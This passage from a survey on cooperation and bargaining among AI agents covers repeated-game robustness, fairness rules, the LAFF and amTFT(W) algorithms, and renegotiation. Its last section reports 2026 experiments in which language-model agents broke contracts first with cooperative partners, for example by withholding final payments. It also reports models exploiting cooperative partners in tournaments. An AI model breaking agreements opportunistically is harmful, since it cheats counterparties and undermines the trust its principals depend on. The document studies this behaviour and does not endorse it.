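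Ely and colleagues find that belief-free strategies can support the full range of folk-theorem payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma when the noise is small enough, but not in most other games, even as the noise vanishes.

*Instability of belief-free equilibria* (Heller) shows that small changes in how opponents behave can also upset these equilibria, and that essentially none is evolutionarily stable. An indifferent player has no reason to return to the prescribed strategy after drifting away from it. An agent can therefore be fully robust to its partner's beliefs and still depend on the partner's behaviour staying almost exactly as expected.

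### When the length of the game is unknown

To keep a partner indifferent, the agent must also know how much the partner values future payoffs. A defection gains the partner 2 points now, so the later punishment must take away exactly 2 points in present value. A later loss counts for less if the match may end first, so punishments that balance the gain at δ = 0.9 are too harsh at δ = 0.95.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, therefore look for strategies that are optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once. They call these Blackwell equilibria, after the mathematician David Blackwell. What the requirement rules out depends on how well players can observe each other.

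Requiring a Blackwell equilibrium rules out very little if players see every move. Two grim-trigger players are in one, since neither gains by defecting at any δ of 1/2 or more. A folk theorem still holds, but players who punish by randomising must get the same immediate payoff from every action they might choose, which weakens some punishments. In one of the paper's examples, an opponent could ordinarily hold a player's payoff down to 1/2, but under this restriction can hold it only to 3/4. The prisoner's dilemma is unaffected because its harshest punishment is defection, which involves no randomising.

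If players see the same noisy signals, they can almost never randomise, except by playing an equilibrium of the single-round game. Cooperation is still possible, but the signals must separate the players' deviations more clearly than Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin required.

With private monitoring and independent errors, the only Blackwell equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round. Suppose that both players are supposed to cooperate in the first round and B sees what looks like a defection. B knows that A is following the equilibrium, so B must have misread A's move. A doesn't know about the misreading, so B's best course is the same as if it had seen cooperation. B will therefore punish only if it is indifferent between punishing and cooperating. A Blackwell equilibrium would need that indifference to hold across a whole range of discount factors, which is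 impossible. Apparent defections therefore go unpunished, and a player loses nothing by defecting. A 2004 folk theorem by Hitoshi Matsushima shows that cooperation is possible under the same kind of monitoring when players know the discount factor.

### When the game itself may change

Payoffs may also vary unpredictably from one deal to the next. Carroll (2021), in *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments*, studies ex post perfect equilibria, in which the strategies must remain an equilibrium for every possible sequence of games. The main results cover one long-lived player, such as a firm, that deals with a series of short-lived ones, such as customers.

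In the main example, a firm is tempted to sell low-quality goods at a high price. If it does, customers stop trusting it until it has spent a period producing worthless goods at its own expense. The firm will accept this penalty only if refusing would cost it more in future business.

| Game in each period | Cost of accepting the penalty | Most the firm can lose per later period | Discount factor needed |
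|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Always the second | 3 | 5 | 3/8 |
| Either may come up | 3 | 4 | 3/7 |

The last row combines the worst of both games, because the firm may face the higher penalty today while expecting the smaller losses afterward. The required δ solves 3(1 − δ) = 4δ. If δ is 0.4, customers can trust the firm in either game when they know which one it will face, but not when they don't know.

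Carroll defends the requirement, even though real players have some idea of what is coming, on the grounds that any outcome it rules out would also fail for some attitude the players might have towards the uncertainty, if those attitudes include an aversion to unknown odds. The method doesn't carry over to two long-lived players, because there may be no single harshest punishment that works in every sequence of games. The results therefore don't cover two companies' agents that deal with each other for years.

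### A few partners who never adapt

Agents that deal mostly with strangers can't rely on repeated meetings, but they may be able to check a record of a stranger's past behaviour. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, analyse a large population in which players meet at random and each sees a few of its partner's past moves against others. They add a small share of committed players, who follow fixed rules whether or not those rules benefit them.

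With the standard payoffs, even a tiny share of committed players undermines cooperation. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and the record doesn't show the difference. A player who sometimes defects therefore does best to defect against partners with clean records. Partners with bad records are then treated at least as well, so a player who always defects comes out ahead. If players respond only to the sampled record, universal defection is the only remaining equilibrium. If they can use more complicated strategies, Heller and Mohlin prove only that full cooperation is impossible. Without the committed players, full cooperation can be an equilibrium in any prisoner's dilemma.

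Cooperation can survive when defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. With the other payoffs unchanged, this requires a sucker's payoff below −1. Players who see at least two past moves then cooperate with partners who have no recorded defections and defect against those with two or more. When they see exactly one defection, they sometimes defect and sometimes cooperate.

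If a single defection were always forgiven, players could defect occasionally at almost no risk. But in this setting, a population of agents that always punished it would destroy its own cooperation, because if each player checks two past moves, each defection leads to about two more. In a worked example with a sucker's payoff of −5 on the same scale, one sixth of ordinary players punish a single defection and the rest overlook it.

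Showing players more of the record doesn't necessarily help. If they also see what their partner's past opponents did, cooperation survives only when a defector gains less than half of what the cooperator loses. The standard payoffs don't meet this condition, since the defector gains 2 and the cooperator loses 3. But if the record shows only how a player treated partners who cooperated, cooperation can survive in every prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a defector then isn't recorded, so players can protect themselves without harming their reputations. A designer of a reputation system for agents could get this benefit by leaving out how agents treated partners who defected.

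### Losses from noise and losses from robustness

One way to separate the two is to drop the demand for robustness and see whether the loss remains. It remains in the shared-signal example and the partnership, where the players know the payoffs, the error rates and each other's strategies exactly but still fall short of efficiency. Only better records, especially ones that show who was at fault, can recover this loss.

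In the stag hunt with known payoffs, the lost point comes entirely from insisting on a guaranteed minimum payoff, since nobody makes errors or misreads anything. Carroll's firm also sees every move perfectly, and it loses its customers' trust only because the equilibrium has to hold for every sequence of games. Heller and Mohlin's players see accurate samples of the record, but their cooperation has to withstand a few partners who don't respond to incentives.

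The two causes can also do much more damage together than either does alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, requiring a strategy to work for every long horizon does not reduce cooperation when players see every move, and cooperation is still possible with private noise alone. When this requirement is combined with private noise, only defection remains. A designer can therefore ask for this kind of robustness if the agents share accurate logs, but would do better to estimate how long the relationship will last if the agents rely on their own error-prone readings.

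## Bargaining when the parties disagree about what is fair

Two hunters who both take hare would agree that hunting stag together is better, but in many dealings the parties want different agreements. One side may refuse the other's terms because it thinks they are unfair or because it is holding out for more, and the refusal looks the same either way. An agent built to resist exploitation may therefore also turn away partners who simply have a different idea of fairness.

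### Two agreements and no common standard

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two agents, Row and Column, each choose a concert, and they benefit only if they choose the same one.

| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Bach | 4 for Row, 1 for Column | 0 for both |
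| Row chooses Stravinsky | 0 for both | 2 for Row, 2 for Column |

This is a bargaining problem, a game with several efficient agreements over which the parties' preferences conflict. The agents only have to settle on one agreement, because an agent that breaks either one gets 0 and so, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, has nothing to gain by cheating.

Both agreements are easy to defend. Bach gives the larger total, 5 points instead of 4. Stravinsky gives both agents the same number of points, and the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1. Economists have proposed several rules for such choices, and the next table applies them to this game, assuming the agents can also draw lots.

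| Rule | What it looks for | Choice | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest total | Bach | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | The largest payoff for the worse-off agent | Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | The largest product of the two payoffs | Toss a coin | 3 | 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | An equal share of the most each could get | Toss a coin | 3 | 1.5 |
| Egalitarian, measured from security values | The largest gain for the agent that gains least | Bach 2/9 of the time | 2.44 | 1.78 |

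The last row of the table measures each agent's gain over the payoff it could guarantee itself. Row can guarantee 4/3 points by choosing Bach a third of the time, and Column can guarantee 2/3 of a point by choosing Bach two thirds of the time. Even two egalitarians can therefore disagree about what is fair if they measure gains from different baselines.

The result also depends on the units used to measure payoffs. If Row's payoffs were recorded on a scale half as large, the two totals would be equal and the egalitarian rule would toss a coin instead of choosing Stravinsky. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules don't depend on the units, but they have other drawbacks. Under the Nash rule, for example, an agent can end up worse off because there is more to share.

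Stastny and colleagues point out that the rules exclude some demands. If the two agreements were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule would choose the second, so an agent that insisted on it would be greedy. In a symmetric game with agreements worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule accepts a coin toss. But when the game is asymmetric and both agreements are reasonable, an agent can't use the rules to tell whether its partner is principled or greedy. A Row player that always chooses Bach may want the largest total, or it may just want 4 points for itself.

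The strict tests make matters worse. Under the rival test, Column must hold out for Stravinsky, because Bach would give it fewer points than Row. If Row insists on Bach just as firmly, both get 0. The security test requires each agent to randomise as described above. Two such agents choose the same concert in only four rounds out of nine, and they average 4/3 and 2/3 of a point. Each would have earned more by agreeing on either concert.

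### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested whether training methods that produce cooperation in social dilemmas also work in bargaining problems. They compared agents trained together with agents trained separately, as agents from two different companies would be.

Stastny and colleagues used two methods. In the first, LOLA, each agent anticipates how its partner will learn. The second is based on approximate Markov tit for tat (amTFT), which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. An amTFT agent learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, and it punishes when its partner departs from the cooperative policy. In Stastny and colleagues' version, the designer chooses which fairness rule defines cooperation.

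In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained agents still cooperated because there was only one obvious way to do so. In the repeated concert game, some pairs trained with LOLA settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. Each pair did well together, but agents from different pairs often failed to agree.

The researchers also built a richer game in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. The agents can pick up some coins only by moving onto them together, which gives the largest total payoff but benefits one agent more. Each agent can also pick up certain coins alone. A fairness rule based on equality lets the disadvantaged agent occasionally collect coins alone, but an amTFT agent that aims to maximize the total payoff treats this as cheating and punishes it.

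To avoid this, Stastny and colleagues designed amTFT(W), where W is a set of acceptable fairness rules. The agent starts with one rule from its set. If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent draws again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain as a disagreement about fairness. The next table gives the scores in the coin game, where 0 means failed cooperation and 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the rules.

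| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts only the largest total | Second agent accepts only the more equal rule | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the more equal rule | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When rigid agents clashed, the score fell to 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised it to 0.69, and making the first one flexible raised it to 0.91. Surprisingly, rigid agents scored 0.92 when they swapped rules, probably because different rules cause conflict only when each agent's rule favours that agent. When each agent's rule favours the other, neither takes anything the other would punish.

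These agents knew each other's rewards, and their designers had given them a short list of fairness rules to recognise. Deployed agents may lack these advantages. A real partner could follow a rule that isn't on the list, or could misstate what it wants.

### The price of being flexible

In the concert game, two flexible agents that draw at random after each failure lose one round on average before they agree. They are equally likely to end up with either concert, so they average 3 and 1.5 points in a long match. A flexible agent that meets a rigid one also agrees quickly, but always on the rigid agent's terms. Designers therefore face the following choice about which kind of agent to build.

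| | Column is rigid about Stravinsky | Column is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Row is rigid about Bach | 0 for both | 4 for Row, 1 for Column |
| Row is flexible | 2 for Row, 2 for Column | 3 for Row, 1.5 for Column |

This game is a version of Chicken. Each designer wants to build a rigid agent if the other builds a flexible one. Row and Column each earn more by being flexible only if more than a third of their partners are rigid. If flexible agents became common, designers would have a reason to build rigid ones.

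Stastny and colleagues describe accepting an additional rule as an improvement for both sides, which is true when the partner insists on that rule. But when the partner is flexible, Column's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5 if it stops insisting on Stravinsky.

They also show that the tradeoff doesn't depend on their algorithm. Suppose Row plays its part of an equilibrium that leads to Bach, while Column plays its part of one that leads to Stravinsky. Row can't average more than 2 points. If it could, it would gain by switching to its Bach policy in the Stravinsky equilibrium, which then wouldn't be an equilibrium. For the same reason, Column can't average more than 1.

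Two unexploitable agents with different norms can therefore get at most 2 and 1, even if they can communicate. They can do better only if at least one of them uses a policy that a partner could exploit. If each agent treats the other's norm as cheating and punishes it forever, both can end up with much less.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

An agent can compromise without rewarding greed if the compromise gives both it and its partner less than they would get from the split the agent considers fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this for agents that can read each other's code.

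Suppose an agent and a partner play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 4 each if they always defect. The partner offers to cooperate in three rounds if the agent cooperates in all four, which would give the agent 9 and the partner 14. The agent would get 5 points more by accepting than from mutual defection, but every partner that could read its code would then make the same offer. Yudkowsky's agent refuses, because it accepts less than its fair share only if its partner also gets less than a fair share.

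Now suppose the partner sincerely believes it deserves 13 points and the agent 10.5. The agent refuses these terms too, but it can accept a deal worth, say, 10 to itself and 11 to the partner. Both get much more than they would from defecting. The partner gets less than the 12 points it would get from the deal the agent considers fair, so it gains nothing by inventing a self-serving standard. Each side can list such deals, starting with the one it considers fair and making each later deal worse for both, and the two can settle on a deal that appears on both lists.

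In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves. In this example, the agent would get 10.5 and the partner 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But the partner's payoff would no longer depend on its own demands, so it could say, out of spite or carelessness, that the agent deserves only 5 points and still get 12. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, a harsher demand always lowers the partner's own payoff, if only slightly. In the concert game, Armstrong's suggestion gives Row 2 points and Column 1 point, the upper limit for two unexploitable agents.

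A later version of Yudkowsky's idea uses probabilities instead of a list. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains it with an ultimatum game in which a proposer offers a split of 10 dollars and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the responder thinks 5 dollars is fair and the proposer offers 4, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would keep 6 dollars if the responder accepted, so its expected payoff is slightly below 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, which is less than it would get by offering an equal split. In general, the responder accepts a low offer with a probability just under 5 divided by the number of dollars the proposer would keep.

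| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance, just under | Proposer expects, just under | Responder expects, just under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% (always accepted) | 5 (exactly) | 5 (exactly) |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 |

*Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a precise form of the rule, in which the responder accepts an offer of 4 with probability 5/6 − ε and an offer of 3 with probability 5/7 − 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the proposer expects 4.94 from the first offer and 4.86 from the second, so greedier offers earn it less.

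The responder bears nearly all of the loss. When offered 4, it expects to get 0.67 less than if it always accepted, and 1.67 less than from an equal split. The proposer loses almost nothing compared with an equal split. *Probabilistic Negotiation* treats this small penalty as an advantage, because a low offer may be an honest mistake.

Whether the rule pays depends on how many proposers respond to it. Suppose that all of them would offer 4 to a responder that always accepts. Under the probabilistic rule, some switch to offering 5 and the others keep offering 4. The responder comes out ahead if more than 40% switch. If it instead refused every offer below 5, it would need more than 80% to switch. The milder rule is therefore much better suited to a population in which many low offers reflect sincere disagreement. (A responder that always accepts might also attract offers well below 4, which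 would strengthen the case for both rules.)

The proposer must know the rule, or be able to predict it, before making its offer. Once the proposer has offered 4, refusing only loses money, so an agent that reconsiders at that point will accept. The LessWrong entry *ultimatum game* contrasts such agents with ones that follow logical decision theory, which takes into account that the proposer may already have predicted the responder's choice. But *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* acknowledges that this solution relies on theorems nobody has yet proved. A company can avoid the problem by publishing its agent's acceptance rule and ensuring that the agent follows it.

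The responder also needs to know how much there is to divide. If the pot contains 8 dollars but the responder believes it contains 10, it will reject a fair offer of 4 about one time in six. Yudkowsky warns that the agent must also consider the partner's other opportunities. Selling a greedy customer half the usual quantity at a lower price won't deter greed if the customer can get the same deal from another seller.

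The rule passes the incentive test because nobody gains by making an unfair demand, but it fails the rival test whenever the responder accepts less than half. It can also fail the security test. If Column thinks Stravinsky is fair and meets a Row that always chooses Bach, Column goes along with Bach slightly less than half the time. This keeps Row's average just below 2 points, but Column averages only about 0.5 when it could have guaranteed itself 0.67.

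The method also requires a definition of fairness. Yudkowsky assumes one and leaves open where it comes from. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later formalisation, gives each player its own set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, so the players can use the method without first agreeing on what is fair.

### Making bullying unprofitable

In a repeated game, an agent can learn what its partner is like before deciding how firm to be. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* presents an algorithm that does this, called LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"). DiGiovanni and Tewari designed it to fix a weakness in agents that only learn the best reply to their partner. In Chicken, such an agent learns to yield to a bully every time and gets a payoff of only 0.25, so anyone who knows they will face such an agent will want to send a bully.

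LAFF uses the egalitarian solution, measured from security values, as its standard of fairness. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) notes that this solution guarantees each player at least its security value. In Chicken, the solution is the turn-taking bargain worth 0.625 to each player.

The algorithm has four plans:

1. Learn the best reply to the partner, but switch to plan 3 if the average payoff stays below a fairness threshold.
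2. Insist on the deal that is best for LAFF among those it can enforce.
3. Play LAFF's part of the fair bargain and punish any departure from it.
4. Play for the security value, but switch to plan 3 if the partner earns about its fair share or more.

LAFF starts with plan 1 and switches plans when its earnings fall clearly short of a target. It tries plans 2, 3 and 4 in order, but returns to plan 1 before trying plan 3 and again before plan 4, in case it can now meet a lower target.

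Under plan 3, LAFF punishes for as few rounds as it can. It divides the partner's gain from cheating, plus a small margin, by the partner's loss per round of punishment, and rounds up. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner gains 2 points by cheating and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so the margin raises the punishment from one round to two. In Chicken, LAFF doesn't need to punish, because a partner that departs from the turn-taking loses at least 0.25 immediately.

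DiGiovanni and Tewari give three examples of how LAFF should treat different partners in Chicken. If the partner tries to bully LAFF by always holding firm, LAFF sticks to its half of the turn-taking, which lowers both sides' payoffs. If the partner copies LAFF's last move, LAFF learns the best reply, because doing so can earn it a fair payoff. If the partner plays the best reply to LAFF's past behaviour, LAFF bullies it by holding firm in every round and takes the full point.

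### What LAFF guarantees

The first of the main theorem's two parts concerns LAFF's own earnings. Against a partner with a fixed rule that reacts to recent moves, LAFF approaches the payoff of the best reply. Against a learner, it approaches either the fair bargain or the best deal it can enforce, depending on what the learner will accept. Against an unpredictable opponent, it approaches its security value. LAFF's total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round roughly halves when a match is eight times as long.

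The second part is the guarantee against exploitation. If a partner follows a fixed rule that prevents LAFF from earning a fair payoff, and the partner would profit from LAFF's caution, then the partner can't average more than its own fair share in the long run.

Both parts hold only with high probability, and the second requires a fair bargain that LAFF can enforce. The first part also excludes the partners that LAFF punishes, including fixed rules that deny it a fair payoff and opponents that would profit from its caution. In short matches, LAFF may fail to detect mild exploitation.

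DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF against seven other algorithms in 11 games, with matches of 200,000 rounds. The next table gives the average payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the first player was a bully.

| Second player | Bully's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (learns the best reply) | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| S++ (switches between leading and following) | 0.86 | 0.61 |
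| LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Another bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |

LAFF earned 0.14 less against the bully than Q-learning did because it refused to give in, but the bully also earned 0.30 less. None of the eight algorithms did better against LAFF than LAFF itself, which earned 0.77 as first player and 0.74 as second. Two designers who both choose LAFF therefore have no reason to switch to any of the others. But the same is true when one designer chooses a bully and the other chooses Q-learning, so each might still choose a bully and hope that the other gives way.

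In a simulated population where successful algorithms spread, LAFF on average took over completely. The researchers scored each algorithm by the worse of its average results in the two roles, because users wouldn't know in advance which role they would have. This scoring favours algorithms that treat their copies fairly, and a company that always had the stronger position might prefer a bullying algorithm.

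In three games, LAFF kept doing worse than it should have against a simple learner and a forgiving version of tit for tat. The researchers suggest that the tests for switching plans were hard to tune, or that the matches were too short.

LAFF passes the incentive test but fails the rival test. It also fails the security test against committed bullies, though it passes against unpredictable opponents that don't profit from its caution. Its main weakness in bargaining is its single standard of fairness. In the concert game, that standard gives Column 1.78 points. If Row always chooses Bach, a Column player using LAFF can get only 1 by going along, so it plays its part of the fair bargain by choosing Bach in two rounds out of nine. Column then averages 0.22 points and Row 0.89, when going along would have given them 1 and 4. LAFF would do this even if Row sincerely wanted the largest total.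 DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may prevent cooperation with agents that follow other reasonable standards.

### Renegotiating a failed bargain

Agents that can't agree on what is fair may still agree that conflict is wasteful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties' agents behave that leaves no party worse off, whatever the agents would otherwise have done. For example, instead of going to war over a territory, two countries could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have, without the deaths and destruction.

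*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies this idea for programs that can read each other's code. In its main example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, nobody meets. Each principal may expect the other's program to give way to one that always insists on its own principal's preferred slot, so both send programs that insist and both get 0.

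The proposed solution is to add a renegotiation step to each program. The programs first work out what they would do without renegotiating. If the result is inefficient and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. In this example, they could fall back on slot 3. A principal still gets its favourite slot whenever the other side would have given way, so being willing to renegotiate doesn't weaken its position.

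The programs might still disagree about which improvement to choose, which would recreate the original problem. To avoid this, each program can name a set of acceptable improvements, which may depend on what the other program will accept. The two then choose an efficient outcome from those in both sets.

The concert game shows which outcomes an agent can safely add to its set. Suppose Row insists on Bach and Column on Stravinsky. Row adds every outcome that gives Column exactly 1 point and itself at least 2. Column gets 1 point from Bach anyway, so these additions give it no new reason to refuse Bach. Column likewise adds every outcome that gives Row exactly 2 points and itself at least 1. The only outcome they both add is worth 2 points to Row and 1 to Column. The programs can carry it out by drawing lots with equal chances among Bach, Stravinsky and no concert.

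DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can guarantee itself at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, without expecting to lose by doing so, if the other player reasons the same way. In the concert game, these payoffs are again 2 and 1. The players might get no more than this, even if they renegotiate repeatedly. If Row also offered outcomes that gave Column more than 1 point, Column would have a reason to refuse Bach and hold out for one of those outcomes.

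A player is guaranteed only the payoff from their worst efficient outcome. In Chicken that payoff is 0.25, the same as the security value. When two agents divide $10, giving everything to one of them is efficient, so neither is guaranteed anything.

The proof only requires each player's program to be the best choice given that player's beliefs about the other, which may be wrong. But the players must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the outcomes described above. When two options seem equally good, they must choose the one that allows more renegotiation. Both must also know all the payoffs and be able to check that the other program follows the renegotiation procedure. Few of today's agents could meet that last condition, though DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that contracts on a blockchain, or national climate laws that depend on other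 countries' laws, could work similarly.

Under these assumptions, renegotiation preserves whatever protection the original program had. The agent behaves as before against a partner that won't renegotiate, and does at least as well against one that will. It gives up the rival test, since Column would rather get 1 point while Row gets 2 than have both get nothing. If Column thinks Stravinsky is fair, it only just passes the incentive test, because Row gets exactly its fair share of 2 points by insisting on Bach.

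Renegotiation could encourage designers to build rigid agents. Without it, a rigid agent risks getting 0 when it meets another rigid one. With it, a rigid Row gets 2 points against a rigid Column, the same as a flexible Row would, and still gets 4 against a flexible Column. The theorem leaves out this effect because it takes each designer's beliefs about the other side as given. If everyone expected everyone else to renegotiate, designers might all build rigid agents, and Row and Column would get 2 and 1 instead of the 3 and 1.5 that two flexible agents would average.

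## How language-model agents behave when they negotiate

The bargaining rules above assume that an agent carries out a strategy its designer chose. Developers now build many negotiating agents on language models, whose behaviour comes from general training and from a prompt describing whom they represent and what they should try to get. Experiments from 2026 suggest that crude cheats gain little from recent models. But the models often cheat cooperative partners, and they miss much of what both sides could gain from a good deal.

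### How well agents protect themselves

The most detailed evidence on exploitation comes from a simulated catering business. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), models play a customer and a supplier who alternate payments and deliveries for 11 weeks. Ingredient prices vary, food spoils and shipments arrive incomplete, but only the supplier sees these problems. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the basic prompt told them to maximise their own payoff.

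The researchers studied how models keep contracts, separately from how they negotiate them, using 180 ready-made contracts and scripted partners. One, the cautious partner, keeps the contract until the other side breaks it, then stops dealing for good, much like grim trigger. It also serves as the benchmark for what a model could have earned in the same role. Another, the exploiter, never pays or delivers anything.

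When the exploiter broke the contract first, the models broke it in return in 89.5% to 100% of games. After that first breach, they kept to the contract in 0% to 22.2% of their turns. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate when it played the customer, and it sometimes kept paying a supplier that had delivered nothing. As a supplier, the same model lost an average of $19.60 a game before it stopped, out of a starting capital of $20 or $40. GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing as a supplier.

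Even a strict agent loses something if it has to move first. The customer pays before anything arrives, so the benchmark customer lost about $56 of its $200 budget to a supplier that never delivered. The benchmark supplier lost nothing, because it could check for the first payment before buying any ingredients. Tit for tat has the same weakness in its opening round, but here the loss is more than a quarter of the budget.

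An agent can also lose money by accepting a bad deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 price negotiations among five models released in 2025. Each agent had a secret limit, either the most it could pay or the least it could accept, and in a third of the negotiations no price met both limits.

When a price acceptable to both sides existed, models broke their own limit less than 1% of the time. When none existed, the right outcome was no deal, but some sellers gave in to pressure. With OpenAI's o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 sold to a copy of itself, it never went below its limit. An agent's average rate of accepting bad deals is therefore a poor guide to how it will fare against a skilled negotiator.

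Agents seem to negotiate better when they reason before acting. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied negotiations among five parties, each with a minimum it was not supposed to go below. When GPT-5.4 Mini answered without reasoning, 67.8% of its agreements left some party below its minimum. With reasoning, 14.7% did.

Models can also spot some traps in contract wording. In a small test in *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme clause, such as a right to refunds for a century. GPT-5.4 and the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B consistently refused.

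These attacks were all fairly simple. The catering exploiter never pretended to cooperate, and no attacker trained against its victim, unlike the shaper that held a small language model to 0.10 points a round. The results are good evidence that current models notice open cheating, but weak evidence that they would withstand an opponent built to exploit them.

### Breaking agreements with cooperative partners

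The models in the catering study were much less reliable when their partner behaved well. The next table shows how they did as suppliers.

| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first | Profit with a cautious but cooperative customer | Profit with a customer that never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 | −$19.60 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 | −$11.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 | $0 |
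| Benchmark | 2.8% | $49.00 | $0 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games with a cooperative supplier, usually by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. It earned about $22 more per game than the benchmark customer. Each contract was a one-off, so the supplier could not retaliate, and withholding the last payment was profitable, just as defecting is in the known last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

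Models broke contracts about as often when an honest supplier had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance, so difficulty doesn't explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of suppliers' breaches, since suppliers sometimes ran short by accident or through poor planning.

Sajja and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt. One told the model not to break the contract first, and to plan ahead so that it wouldn't have to. Another said that the game would be repeated and that the model could lose future contracts with the same partner if it committed a breach. Instructions of these two kinds cut the share of games with a breach to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Most of the other additions, including advice to stop following a contract once the other side clearly had, made no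 significant difference.

The models therefore retaliated without encouragement but had to be told to cooperate. Cooperation also cost them money. With both instructions in the prompt, customers' earnings fell towards the benchmark and suppliers' fell well below it. The benchmark supplier earned more while keeping its contracts, so part of the loss came from poor planning. A company that judged its agents only by profit per contract would still be tempted to leave the instructions out.

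### Whether agents forgive

Early experiments gave language models a reputation for being unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, first released in 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues reported that GPT-4 kept defecting in the prisoner's dilemma after its partner defected only once. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player might make mistakes.

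Later work found large differences between developers. In 2025 Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which language models played alongside classic strategies such as tit for tat. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile opponents, which badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude restored cooperation most readily. Unforgiving play therefore depended on the model and the prompt, so a designer can't assume that a new model will be unforgiving.

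The catering study comes closest to a test with noise, since a cooperative supplier can fail to deliver through bad luck. The customer sees only what arrives, so it can't tell bad luck from cheating. When a cooperative supplier fell short first, all three models always broke the contract in return and never went back to complying. But the benchmark supplier fell short in only about 3% of its games, and the models had no prospect of further business to make forgiveness worthwhile.

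These results don't show how two language models would recover from an accidental defection in a long relationship, where tit for tat loses so much. To find out, an experimenter would have to reverse a small share of the models' moves at random, as Fudenberg and colleagues did with people, and vary what the models are told about the errors.

### How firmness affects joint gains

In the price negotiations run by Bergemann and colleagues, the model that opened most firmly got better terms and also closed more deals, though a firm negotiator might be expected to close fewer. As a seller, o3 first asked for about three times its minimum price, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller. It closed 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides and kept 77.0% of the gains from them.

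Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accommodating buyer, raised its offers fastest and gave up soonest. It did badly on both measures, closing 86.4% of the possible deals and keeping 24.3% of the gains. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the seller that conceded most slowly, had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers, at 91.7%. The comparison shows that a model can make a high first demand and still be willing to move afterwards, but the models differ in too many other ways to show that a firm opening caused o3's success.

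When firmness came from training, it did reduce the number of deals. Two small Qwen3 models trained to imitate successful negotiations roughly doubled their share of the gains but closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in their share. The reward did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a missed opportunity, so this second stage mainly taught the models to close deals.

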